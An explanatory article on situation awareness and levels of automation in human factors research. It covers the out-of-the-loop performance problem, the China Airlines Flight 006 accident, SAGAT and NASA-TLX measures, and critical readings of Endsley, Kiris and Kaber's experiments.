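# Endsley and Kaber's levels of automation, situation awareness and out-of-the-loop performance

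## Situation awareness and how automation may weaken it

Situation awareness (SA) is knowing what is happening around a task, what it means and what will happen next. The concept comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It spread from military flying to air traffic control, power plants and medicine, where automation was taking over more of the work and people were acting less and watching more. In the 1990s Mica Endsley, an engineer then at Texas Tech University, argued that this change reduces people's SA, so that they notice a failure of the automation late and take over from it badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The loop is the cycle of watching a system, acting on it and seeing the effect. With Esin Kiris and David Kaber, Endsley also tested a remedy in which the person and the computer share a task instead of the computer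 doing all of it.

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, fell most of the way to the Pacific. Kaber and Endsley use the accident as an example in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), but they get much of it wrong. They describe a 1989 Air China flight whose autopilot, by using the rudder, hid a gradual engine failure until the autopilot itself failed. In fact, the autopilot never failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the sequence in detail.

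The airplane was cruising at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on the right wing stopped responding to its throttle, and about a minute and a half later the engine flamed out. The other engines pushed the airplane to the right, and the autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further left. The autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing panels that roll an airplane, and not the rudder, which the training manual told pilots to use. The captain knew the engine had failed, but he was watching the airspeed fall. He did not regularly scan the wheel, and with his hands off it he could not feel it turn. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds of this, he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster. The airplane had already rolled past 45 degrees. It dropped into cloud, and he regained control at about 9,500 feet. All 274 people aboard survived,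 two with serious injuries.

The investigators wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the coming loss of control and that the captain had stayed outside the "control loop". They found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the instruments, and they listed over-reliance on the autopilot only as a contributing factor. The first officer noticed the bank and called it out, although he had been on the same automated flight.

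### Endsley's model

Endsley defined SA in 1988 and published a full model of it in 1995, then summarized both in a 2000 lecture, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. The definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts (Level 1 SA), understanding what they mean (Level 2 SA), and projecting how they will develop in the near future (Level 3 SA).

A driver in the middle lane of a highway wants to leave at the next exit. That goal determines which mental model the driver uses, a mental model being stored knowledge of how some part of the world behaves, in this case traffic near an exit. The mental model directs the driver's attention to the signs, the mirror and the right-hand lane, and away from the oncoming traffic. The driver sees a truck in the right-hand lane and a row of brake lights ahead of it (Level 1 SA). Knowing how such queues form, the driver understands that the truck must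 soon slow down and that the space in front of it is a bad place to aim for (Level 2 SA). The driver also predicts that this space will close within a few seconds (Level 3 SA). The driver decides to pull in behind the truck, then eases off, signals and steers. These actions change the scene, and the process repeats.

What people perceive can also change their goals. Suppose a strip of torn tire appears in the lane. The driver was not looking for it, but notices it and switches from trying to make the exit to trying to avoid a collision. The driver then uses a different mental model, of braking distances and what the car behind is likely to do. Endsley describes people as constantly alternating between directing their attention according to their goals and having it drawn by events. On this reading, the captain of Flight 006 kept his attention on one instrument because his goal was to save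 airspeed. Seeing the roll on the instrument beside it might have changed that goal, but he did not look there in time.

Attention and working memory are limited, but experience helps people get around some of the limits. A practiced driver who recognizes a pattern of brake lights understands almost at once what it means and what will probably happen next. However, habits that need so little attention also leave people less aware of unfamiliar cues.

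In the model, decision and action are separate stages that follow SA. A driver who is fully aware of the traffic can still make a bad decision, such as dashing for a gap, or decide well and brake clumsily, and a driver with poor awareness may get through by luck.

### From automation to a poor takeover

Endsley and Kiris (1995) attributed the out-of-the-loop problem to loss of manual skill and loss of SA. They proposed that lapses of vigilance, complacency, changed feedback, and a shift from active to passive processing of information contribute to the loss of SA. Kaber and Endsley later listed lapses of vigilance, complacency, loss of SA and loss of skill as four separate consequences of automation. The earlier scheme is clearer, since a lapse of vigilance harms a takeover mainly by causing the person to miss information.

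Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, fades with time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews several studies in which people could not sustain vigilance over hours. It also cites an analysis of incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which 77% of incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable lapse of vigilance. The figure is less certain than it appears because both the over-reliance and the lapses were judged from accounts that people wrote after the event.

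Complacency has more to do with trust than with tiredness. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes the reporting system's definition, which centers on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people without pilot training did three tasks in a simulated flight: tracking, fuel management and monitoring the aircraft's systems. They detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the systems by hand, but caught far fewer of the automation's failures when it did the monitoring and they handled the other two tasks. Gouraud and colleagues report that this drop did not occur when supervising the automation was their only job. So people seem to have missed failures because they were attending to the other tasks. If that is right, a remedy has to involve people in the task that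 the machine is doing, not just keep them busy.

Automation changes feedback when it removes or alters the signals a person used to get. A driver whose car steers itself no longer feels the wheel pull when a tire is soft. Similarly, the captain of Flight 006 could tell only by sight how much control the autopilot was applying.

Passive processing means following what another agent does instead of working it out oneself. As Kaber and Endsley describe the role, someone who accepts or rejects a computer's actions still scans the displays but does not plan, choose or carry anything out. That person may therefore see the numbers without understanding them. Passive processing threatens Level 2 SA in particular, and after their navigation experiment Endsley and Kiris judged it the most likely way that automation weakens SA. Gouraud and colleagues cite laboratory work in which Christopher Wickens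 and Colin Kessel found that operators who were not controlling a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. But taking people's hands off the controls changes their feedback as well as their processing, so the effect of passive processing is hard to isolate.

These four routes all end in a loss of SA, but decay of manual skill does not. A driver who has not handled a skid for ten years may see it begin, know what it is, foresee where the car will go and still turn the wheel wrongly. That driver would benefit from practice but not from a better display. Skills also take weeks or years to fade, so an experiment lasting an afternoon is unlikely to detect the effect.

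If the trouble comes from removing people from a task, how much of the task they keep should matter. A level of automation is a particular division of a task's functions between person and computer, and an intermediate level is any division short of full manual control or full automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote operation of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They listed ten levels, from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. In between, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the human approves, then acts unless the human stops it. These levels mostly describe who decides and who informs whom. Endsley and Kaber instead built their ten-level taxonomy around four functions of a task, and tested it in *Level of automation effects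 on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

### Measuring awareness and workload

To show that automation lowers SA, an experimenter needs a measure of SA that does not depend on how well the person performs. Self-ratings are a poor measure because people cannot report what they have missed. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the display, asks questions about the situation and then resumes the simulation. In a driving simulator, the experimenter might ask where the nearest vehicle on the right was (Level 1 SA), whether it was leaving the driver enough room to merge (Level 2 SA) and whether it or the driver would reach the exit first (Level 3 SA). The simulator records the facts, so the experimenter can score each answer as right or wrong,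 usually within some tolerance.

The freezes themselves might disturb people. Endsley tested this in two studies, reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), and concluded that the interruptions did not intrude on normal behavior. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the freezes cause no disturbance. The studies also leave open whether people who expect a quiz watch more widely than they would at work. If they do, SAGAT would overstate the SA of bored people monitoring automation in ordinary service. In their ten-level experiment, Kaber and Endsley used some trials for freezes and others for automation failures, so no freezes interrupted the trials that measured recovery. As a result, the experiment doesn't show what participants were aware of at the moment the automation failed.

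Workload needs its own measure, because a design might preserve SA by exhausting people. NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is a questionnaire in which people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They then go through the 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating the overall score is

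(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

A workload rating records how the work felt to the person doing it, so unlike a SAGAT answer, it can't be checked against outside facts. The ratings can still surprise designers; in the 2000 lecture, Endsley cites research in which people rated the workload of plain monitoring as high.

### Does the concept explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that SA belongs in a scientific explanation at all. Charles Billings of Ohio State University raised this concern in 1995, in the opening commentary at a conference whose proceedings Garland and Endsley (1995) edited as *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. He called SA an abstraction and told the audience, "You should not use it to explain a human error", because the explanation is circular. It attributes a pilot's wrong response to a loss of SA, but infers that loss from the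 wrong response itself.

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism by classing both SA and complacency as folk models. A folk model, as they use the term, replaces one label with another instead of breaking a phenomenon into parts that can be studied. It can be applied to nearly any case, and no observation can refute it.

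Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008. They pointed to many experiments in which researchers had measured SA separately from performance. Claims about SA could therefore be tested, and SA scores that failed to predict anything would count against the concept. The distinction is also useful in practice, as Billings had seen despite his doubts. If operators know less than the available information would allow, they need training or a better display. If the information never reaches them, the designer has to supply it. A record of poor performance alone does not show which problem occurred. Endsley's 2015 reply deals more with misreadings of the model. For example, the three levels are not a fixed sequence, since people often use their understanding of a situation to fill in facts they have not perceived. That answers critics who found the model too mechanical, but it does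 little to answer the charge of circularity.

Measuring SA separately from performance avoids the circular reasoning, within limits. In an experiment with SAGAT, people can score badly and recover well, or score well and recover badly, and either result counts against the theory. No such test is possible after an accident. The account above of the captain's goals and attention is plausible and fits the flight recorder data, but nobody measured his SA during Flight 006, so Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies in full. A correlation in the laboratory also does not prove that low SA causes slow takeovers, since taking people off the controls might cause both.

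The statistics can also be circular. Endsley's meta-analysis of SA measures, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021, found that they were good predictors of performance. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues objected in 2020 that it pooled only positive, statistically significant correlations. The stated reason was that not every SA measure is relevant to performance. But if a measure counts as relevant only once it has predicted performance, the measures that remain are bound to predict it. Researchers who want to use SA scores to answer the folk-model objection have to choose their questions beforehand and report those that did not predict performance.

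## The 1995 navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used SAGAT to test whether automation lowers SA and whether low SA is associated with a poor takeover. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with varying amounts of help from a simulated expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a decision. The experimenters then made the expert system fail and measured how long participants took to decide without it.

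The concern that led to the experiment came from work on fighter cockpits. In a report for the US Air Force, *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) explained that an expert system generally works with probabilities, selecting the option its rules rate most likely to be correct. A designer can show the pilot these probabilities and leave the choice open, or let the system decide and save the pilot some work. Endsley and Kiris warned that a pilot who takes no part in the decision may lose information needed for SA or for decisions later in the flight.

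### Five ways to divide a decision

The experiment's five conditions came from a 1987 conference paper on expert systems for advanced cockpits, in which Endsley listed five ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine: manual control, decision support, consensual AI, monitored AI and full automation. "AI" here means a rule-based expert system.

A route problem from the 1993 report shows how the five levels of automation differ. A driver on the outskirts of a town is running late and can afford only four gallons of gas. The driver has estimates of the fuel and time needed for each of three roads, and the expert system gives the probability that each road is the best choice.

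| Road | Fuel | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

The freeway is fastest but uses 0.2 gallons more than the driver can spare. Of the other two roads, the highway uses slightly more fuel but saves 35 minutes, so it is the best choice.

Under manual control, the driver chooses the highway without advice. With decision support, the driver also sees the expert system's probabilities but still makes the choice. With consensual AI, the expert system selects the highway and acts on that choice only if the driver agrees. With monitored AI, it selects the highway and goes ahead unless the driver vetoes the choice, so doing nothing has the same result as checking the choice and approving it. Under full automation, the expert system selects the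 highway and takes it without the driver's input.

The car ends up on the same road every time, but the driver has less and less reason to compare the roads. If the highway turns out to be closed and the expert system fails at the same moment, a driver who compared the roads knows that the freeway takes too much gas and turns onto the main road. A driver who goes only by the probabilities might take the freeway, which ranked second, and run out of gas. Even if both drivers recall that the freeway takes 4.2 gallons (Level 1 SA), only the first has understood that this rules it out (Level 2 SA).

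Endsley and Kiris wrote the problem for a different experiment, on how an expert system should show its confidence. Forty-five Air Force pilots and 45 students each worked through six problems of this kind and ten about air combat. Some saw no probabilities, while others saw them as percentages, bars, ranks or the words "high", "medium" and "low". People decided fastest with the words, averaging 10.0 seconds across both tasks, against 12.9 with no probabilities and 14.7 with percentages. Seeing the probabilities did not make people more likely to pick the option the expert system rated best. Endsley and Kiris inferred that people were combining the advice with their own reasoning.

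These results help in interpreting the experiment on expert system failure, although they don't measure the effects of failure themselves. They suggest that people who receive advice can keep thinking about the problem, which an intermediate level of automation is supposed to encourage. The driving problems were also easy, since students missed the best road only 8.8% of the time and pilots 4.6%. With so few errors, accuracy could differ little between conditions, so decision time is probably the more sensitive measure.

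### Slower decisions and poorer comprehension

When the expert system failed, people who had been working with automation took longer to make decisions than people who had been navigating manually. These slower decisions were associated with low SA. Endsley and Kiris also found that the amount of control people kept was a major factor in how much SA they lost. People still lost SA at the intermediate levels, where they shared the decision with the system, but they lost less than under full automation.

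Under automation, people scored lower on questions about what the information meant (Level 2 SA), but their knowledge of the information itself (Level 1 SA) did not drop comparably. They seem to have read the display without fully working out what it implied for the trip. Endsley's later experiment with Kaber, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a different effect on SA, so this pattern may depend on the task.

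Endsley and Kiris measured a delay in deciding, not in noticing that something had gone wrong. The out-of-the-loop problem includes both, and a person might be slow at one and quick at the other. The captain of Flight 006, for example, had to notice that the autopilot was running out of control authority before he could decide anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people decide during a takeover than about how they notice the need for one.

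To check whether automation lowered SA and slowed decisions separately, researchers could compare people who worked at the same level of automation. If poor comprehension causes slow decisions, those with the lowest SAGAT scores should also tend to be the slowest to decide after the failure. If SAGAT scores and decision times are related only across levels, some other difference between the levels could explain both.

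### The case for passive processing

Endsley and Kiris argued largely by elimination that passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss of SA. Of the causes they had proposed, it best fits a task in which people still know the facts but understand them less well, and in which the main difference between conditions is who works out the answer.

Lapses of vigilance do not explain the results well. People whose attention has drifted should miss facts, but the Level 1 SA scores did not show this. Kaber and Endsley also say that vigilance problems usually come from prolonged monitoring, whereas a navigation task with repeated decisions keeps giving people something new to look at. This is good but indirect evidence against vigilance as the main cause. SAGAT tests what people know when the simulation stops, not how steadily they have been watching, and easy factual questions could fail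 to reveal a modest lapse.

Changed feedback is also an unlikely cause. A person choosing a route from a display does not rely on the pull of a steering wheel or the sound of an engine, so automating the choice removes no such signal. The conditions did differ in the information shown, because the expert system added its advice. People reading that advice may spend less time on the estimates behind it. That would be a problem of divided attention, which a designer might fix by changing the display without giving people more control.

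Complacency is much harder to exclude. The Level 1 SA scores are evidence against drivers failing to look at the display, but complacent drivers could also have read the display without checking the recommendation. A driver who trusts the expert system may see all three fuel estimates and never compare them with the four-gallon limit. That driver would do well on Level 1 SA and badly on Level 2 SA, as the passive-processing account also predicts. The two explanations differ only in whether the driver skipped the comparison because the role did not require it or because the driver trusted the system to have done it.

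An experiment could test whether trust in the expert system or the person's role causes the low comprehension by varying the system's reliability while keeping the role the same. If trust is the cause, people should check an unreliable system more carefully, and their comprehension should recover. If the role is the cause, comprehension should stay low even when people have good reason to be suspicious. The 1995 experiment varied the role but not the reliability, so its results cannot show which is the cause.

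A lack of recent practice could also explain the slow decisions, though Endsley and Kiris did not list it as a cause. People under manual control had been making route choices right up to the failure, while people under full automation had been watching a program make them. The first group might have been faster because it had warmed up. That difference would not be due to skill decay or a lack of SA. To test this explanation, an experimenter could give everyone under automation a few unrelated route problems to solve by hand just before the failure. This would restore their practice without telling them anything about the current trip.

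Independent evidence supports the idea that working something out has a different effect from reading the answer. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf had people either read pairs of related words or produce the second word themselves from its first letter and a rule. People remembered the words they produced better than the words they read. The parallel with navigation is loose, because Slamecka and Graf measured memory for single words. A general benefit to memory might also improve Level 1 SA, but in the navigation experiment only Level 2 SA (comprehension) clearly suffered.

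The passive-processing account also fits the intermediate levels imperfectly. Kaber and Endsley describe accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a passive role, which closely matches the person's role under consensual AI and monitored AI, two of the three intermediate levels. Only the third, decision support, clearly leaves the choice with the person. If accepting or rejecting a decision is passive, it is not obvious why consensual AI and monitored AI should protect SA.

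Passivity probably comes in degrees. A driver who must give consent has at least one moment to consider whether the highway is a sensible choice. A driver with a veto also has a reason to consider it, but doesn't have to respond. Under full automation, the driver's judgment would not affect the choice. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers specify in advance how active each role is. For example, they could record how often people at each level compare the options before responding, then test whether this predicts comprehension better than the level of automation does.

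An intermediate level of automation can also have drawbacks that a measure of SA does not detect. The 1993 report cites a simulated flight experiment by Anthony Aretz and colleagues in which pilots had to request advice from an expert system. The effort of asking lowered their overall performance on the mission. When the advice appeared automatically, pilots did better than those who had none. A step that keeps a person involved may therefore do harm if it takes too much work at a busy moment.

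### Long service and rare failures

One strength of the navigation experiment is that a short laboratory task can show automation affecting people before they have had time to become bored or out of practice. If poor comprehension can appear within a single session, frequent refresher training in manual skills will not be enough to prevent it.

For the same reason, the experiment gives no estimate of how much skill decay adds to the problem. Choosing between roads is an everyday ability, but many takeovers require a specialized skill that a person may not have practiced for months, such as hand-flying an airplane at high altitude. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare people with different histories of automation use, or retest the same people after a long period without manual practice. They would also need to test the skill on its own, with the situation fully explained,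 to avoid mistaking poor SA for poor skill.

Long, uneventful monitoring is equally hard to reproduce. Operators of a reliable system may spend hours watching displays on which nothing important happens. In a navigation task, each new decision gives people a reason to look, even when the expert system will make the choice. People might keep up their Level 1 SA in such a task but lose it during a quiet night shift. The 1995 experiment found no perception problem, but this is weak evidence that experienced operators will not have one.

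Trust also takes time to build. Kaber and Endsley note that complacency usually develops with highly reliable automation. An operator can learn little about reliability from a few correct decisions. An expert system that chose wrongly a quarter of the time would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). After ten good recommendations an operator should still be cautious, but after thousands they have much better grounds for trust and less reason to check the next one. If complacency adds to the harm done by passive processing, the loss of comprehension could be greater after years of reliable operation than it was in the laboratory.

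## The 1999 taxonomy and experiment

The navigation experiment divided one decision between a driver and an expert system. Most operators have other tasks besides deciding, and a designer can automate one of these tasks without automating the others. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy therefore assigns four functions separately: monitoring (scanning displays to see the state of the system), generating (forming options or strategies), selecting (deciding on one) and implementing (carrying it out). They intended it for aircraft, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remotely operated machines, where operators have several goals at once and too little time for all their tasks.

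Endsley and Kaber tested ten levels of automation on thirty university students. They summarized the results in 1997, two years before publishing the full paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

### Ten levels, four functions

Each function belongs to the person, to the computer or to both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
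|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
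| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber, in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (2000), matched five of these levels to the cockpit of the MD-11 airliner. Batch Processing resembles the modes in which the pilot sets a speed, heading or altitude and the autopilot holds it. Under Shared Control the pilot switches between programming the flight computer and setting values on a control panel, and under Decision Support the pilot programs a whole flight plan. Under Supervisory Control the computer flies, but the pilot can step in and enter a new plan. Under Full Automation the computer has complete control.

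The MD-11's real automation was at the low end of the taxonomy and often only helped pilots carry out actions, according to Mississippi State University and SA Technologies' *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, which covers the project's first year. Levels 9 and 10 were hypothetical for this airplane. To simulate the high levels, the researchers had to assume an expert system that could generate flight plans, judge their safety and efficiency, and pick the best.

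The level numbers are a fair guide to how much the computer does. In 42 of the 45 possible pairs of levels, the higher-numbered level gives the computer at least as much of every function. The three exceptions are neighboring levels. From level 3 to level 4, the person regains part of implementing. From level 6 to level 7, the person takes over all of selecting, and from level 7 to level 8, the person regains a share of generating. In each case the computer takes on more of another function, so neither level is simply more automated than the other. A difference in results between levels 3 and 4, 6 and 7, or 7 and 8 therefore can't be attributed to "more automation".

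Each of the four functions can be assigned to a person, a computer or both, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Endsley and Kaber chose ten, based on what people and computers could do in the fields they had studied. They left out the arrangement in which a computer does all the monitoring and a person does everything else, as with a smoke alarm. The computer monitors alone only under Full Automation, and the person and computer share monitoring at levels 2 to 9, so the experiment can show little about automating the monitoring itself.

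The taxonomy is better suited to studying the other three functions, because many pairs of levels differ in only one of them. Levels 2 and 4 differ only in who generates the options, as do levels 3 and 5. Levels 5 and 8 differ only in who selects, as do levels 7 and 9. If students do worse at one level in such a pair than at the other, the change in that function is the likely reason.

### Too many targets

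Endsley and Kaber based the task on an earlier one by Tulga and Sheridan. Boxes of different colors and sizes moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds. Students earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the center. They earned nothing for a half-finished elimination, and there were always more boxes than they could eliminate.

The students therefore needed a strategy. If a box would reach the center in six seconds but took eight to eliminate, starting on it would waste six seconds, during which another box that the student could have eliminated might get through. In this task, monitoring means watching the boxes, generating means working out possible orders for eliminating them, selecting means choosing one order, and implementing means eliminating the boxes. When students took part in implementing, they picked targets one at a time. With Batch Processing,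 they put several targets in a queue, and the computer worked through it.

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions. Students also rated their workload on NASA-TLX.

Kaber and Endsley do not say how they assigned students to levels. Each of the 30 students did four trials, so if each trial used one level, no student could have worked at more than four of the ten levels. The 120 trials would give 12 per level if divided equally. Six of those 12 would have been failure trials, which gives 18 takeovers per level. If each student stayed at one level throughout, only three people produced those 18 takeovers, and one unusually quick student could have changed that level's result.

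### Doing more and missing less

While the automation was working, students handled the most tasks at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped with the manual work of eliminating targets but left the planning to them. They did considerably better than under Manual Control, and better than at levels where the computer also helped generate or select options.

Students handled fewer tasks when they and the computer both generated options (levels 4, 5, 6 and 8) than when they generated options alone (levels 2 and 3). According to the 1999 paper, joint generation was also significantly worse than having the computer generate the options alone. Kaber and Endsley suggested that the generating role may have overloaded the students. That can't be the whole explanation, since students did best at levels 2 and 3, where they generated all the options themselves. The extra work more likely came from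 having two sets of options. A student who already has a plan must read the computer's plan, compare the two and perhaps start again, while the targets keep moving. The experiment did not test this directly, though recording how long students looked at the computer's suggestions would have helped.

Who made the selection mattered much less. Kaber and Endsley found that the number of tasks handled at level 6, where the person and computer selected jointly, did not differ significantly from the number at level 5, where the person selected, or level 8, where the computer did. Performance also did not differ significantly between levels 7 and 9. The 1999 paper describes the gain from automated selection as slight.

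The levels rank differently by the number of targets that reached the center. Students missed the most under Manual Control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. Targets could also collide, so handling more targets did not necessarily mean missing fewer. Which level looks best therefore depends on how serious an error would be. On a packing line, where a missed item means a small loss, a manager might prefer levels 2 and 3. In a refinery control room, where one neglected task could start a fire, levels 7 and 8 look better as long as the automation works.

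### Slow recovery after queuing

Students recovered better from a failure when they had been taking part in implementing. They took longest to regain control after working at levels 3 and 8, where they had queued targets in advance, and they then handled fewer tasks by hand. In the 2000 lecture, Endsley plotted the mean recovery times on an axis that ended at 30. The unit was presumably seconds, since each manual period lasted a minute. If so, students recovered within 30 seconds on average, even after working at the slowest levels.

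Kaber and Endsley attributed the slow recovery to students paying less attention to the present, including the computer's failure, while they planned future targets. Similarly, a driver working out the next three turns might miss a warning light.

A simpler explanation is that these students were out of practice at eliminating targets by hand. That could explain why recovery was slower at level 3 than at level 2, since the two levels differ only in implementing. But queuing seems to have added a separate problem, because the computer also did all the implementing at levels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and Kaber and Endsley do not list those levels among the worst.

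The result at level 8 also counts against the idea that any involvement protects people. At level 9 the computer does everything it does at level 8 and also generates the options alone. Students at level 8 therefore had more to do, yet recovery at that level was among the two slowest. The kind of work they did seems to have mattered more than the amount, because planning ahead kept them busy with the task but not with its current state.

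In a lecture, Endsley describes people who queue tasks in advance as the "most out-of-the-loop". Judged by how work is divided between human and computer, that description would fit Full Automation instead. If people who queue tasks are called out-of-the-loop only because they recover slowly, the label can't explain why they recover slowly. Billings had warned about this circularity. The attention account avoids it because researchers could check attention separately from recovery time, for instance by tracking where people look just before a failure.

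Even if queuing caused the delay, the reason may be replanning rather than inattention, because students who lose a queue also lose their plan and have to make another. A loud alarm at the moment of failure would help separate the two explanations. It should remove most of the delay if students hadn't noticed that the computer had stopped, but little of it if they were replanning.

Levels 3 and 8 performed well until the automation failed. Level 3 was one of the two best levels for tasks handled, and level 8 was one of the two with the fewest targets missed. A company that tested its automation only in normal running might well choose one of them. Action Support, at level 2, was a better compromise in this task because students handled many more tasks than they did unaided and still did some of the implementing themselves.

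### Better comprehension with less to decide

In the target task, students scored higher on comprehension at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at the other levels, including Manual Control. At those four levels, the computer shares the selecting or does all of it, and students better understood which tasks had priority and which were complete. The 1995 experiment, by contrast, had linked automation to poorer comprehension. Workload was also lower when the computer did the selecting. The levels did not differ significantly on questions about perception (Level 1 SA) or projection (Level 3 SA).

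Kaber and Endsley attributed the result to overload. They argued that students at the other levels had to select and monitor as well as generate strategies, which may have left them too little time to perceive the targets. The workload ratings fit this explanation, but two other results don't. First, level 7 was among the low-scoring levels even though the computer generated all the options there. Monitoring can't explain this either, because students shared it with the computer at both level 7 and level 9, which differ only in the selecting function. Second, students who had too little time to perceive the targets should have done worse on Level 1 SA, but there was no significant sign of that. The results are still consistent with a narrower explanation, that students saw the targets well enough but selecting took up the time they needed to work out which ones mattered.

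Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* (1996), makes the link with workload less certain. Thirty people did a similar control task at five of the ten levels while also monitoring a gauge, and the time the automation was on varied from none to all of the task. The level of automation affected their SA but had little effect on their workload, which depended mainly on how long the automation was on. SA can therefore differ between levels even when people feel about equally loaded. Batch Processing did well, as it had in the experiment with ten levels. It gave the best overall performance, though not when the automation ran the whole time.

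Another possibility is that participants could answer the questions because they had watched the computer take the most important targets first, not because they had worked out which ones mattered. This would explain the low scores at level 7, where the computer offers options but does not show which it would choose. It would also make the higher scores less valuable, since someone who learned the priorities this way may not be able to set new ones after the computer fails. Researchers could test this by asking about targets that had only just appeared, before the computer had dealt with any of them.

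A difference in pace between the two tasks may explain why the results differ from those of 1995. Drivers in the navigation task had little other reason to think about the roads once they no longer had to choose one, whereas students in the target task still had a crowded screen to follow and had more time to make sense of it when selection was automated. If so, slowing the targets should shrink the advantage of automated selection and might even reverse it. Endsley and Kaber varied the division of work but not the pace, so their experiment did not test this explanation or their own.

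### Good awareness, poor recovery

At level 8, students had relatively good comprehension but were among the slowest to recover. At level 2, comprehension was poorer, but students recovered better. Higher SA scores therefore did not guarantee a better takeover, which counts against a simple version of the claim that automation harms takeovers by lowering SA.

A more careful version could still be true, because SAGAT may not have measured the knowledge that mattered. In the 2000 lecture, Endsley separates awareness of the system from awareness of the automation that controls it. The comprehension scores reflected how well students understood the priority and completion of tasks. A student could know all of that and still not realize that the computer had stopped working. In that case, SA did fail at level 8, but it was a kind of SA that these scores did not measure. This explanation needs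 its own evidence, because the theory could be defended this way after any disappointing result. Asking students at every level of automation what the automation was doing would provide some.

Endsley's model also allows for the split, because it separates decision and action from SA. Students at level 8 may have known which targets mattered but been slow to form a plan and carry it out by hand.

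### Forty minutes and three failures a trial

The small number of students is the most serious weakness. Ten levels of automation give 45 pairs to compare on each measure. If the levels had no effect, uncorrected comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about two false differences per measure on average (45 × 0.05 = 2.25). The results on comprehension and joint generation are more believable than an isolated difference between two levels, because each follows one function across several levels. The finding on queuing rests on only two levels. The lack of significant differences in Level 1 and Level 3 SA is also weak evidence that automation had no effect on them, since a study with so few students per level could easily miss a real effect.

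The failures were also far more frequent than in most real work. Students spent three minutes of each ten-minute failure trial working by hand, so they had good reason to expect another failure soon. As in the navigation experiment, they had little chance to grow complacent or bored. This may have improved the results for levels 9 and 10 in particular, since those levels leave people the least to do.

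Each student spent only 40 minutes on the trials, too little time to become an expert. Experienced operators might choose between options faster, and so lose less comprehension when they do the selecting themselves. By July 2000, Kaber had recruited private pilots to fly a simulated MD-11 at five of the levels. They were to face the same situation, including a late change of runway, as the crew of American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Kaber also planned a study with airline pilots, who needed a different scenario because most would already know how that flight ended.

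## Later experiments, pooled results and professional operators

Comprehension fell with automation in the 1995 experiment, but in the 1999 experiment it was highest at levels where the computer did or shared the selecting. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) used a third task, operating a telerobot, a robot that a person controls from a distance. Ten students worked at five levels of automation and spent about 15 hours each on the experiment, which gave them far more practice than the 1999 students, whose trials took 40 minutes.

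At the higher levels of automation, the students worked faster and rated the work as less demanding. They had the most collisions at the two ends of the range, which suggests that sharing the work helped them avoid obstacles. They took longest to recover after full automation, whereas in 1999 recovery was slowest after queuing. Only Level 3 SA changed, and it fell as automation rose.

The three experiments therefore disagree about whether automation harms SA and about which level of SA it affects. Differences between their tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A person moving a robot by hand has to predict where it will be in a second or two, and someone who only watches has less reason to. This is a guess, because none of the experiments compared tasks.

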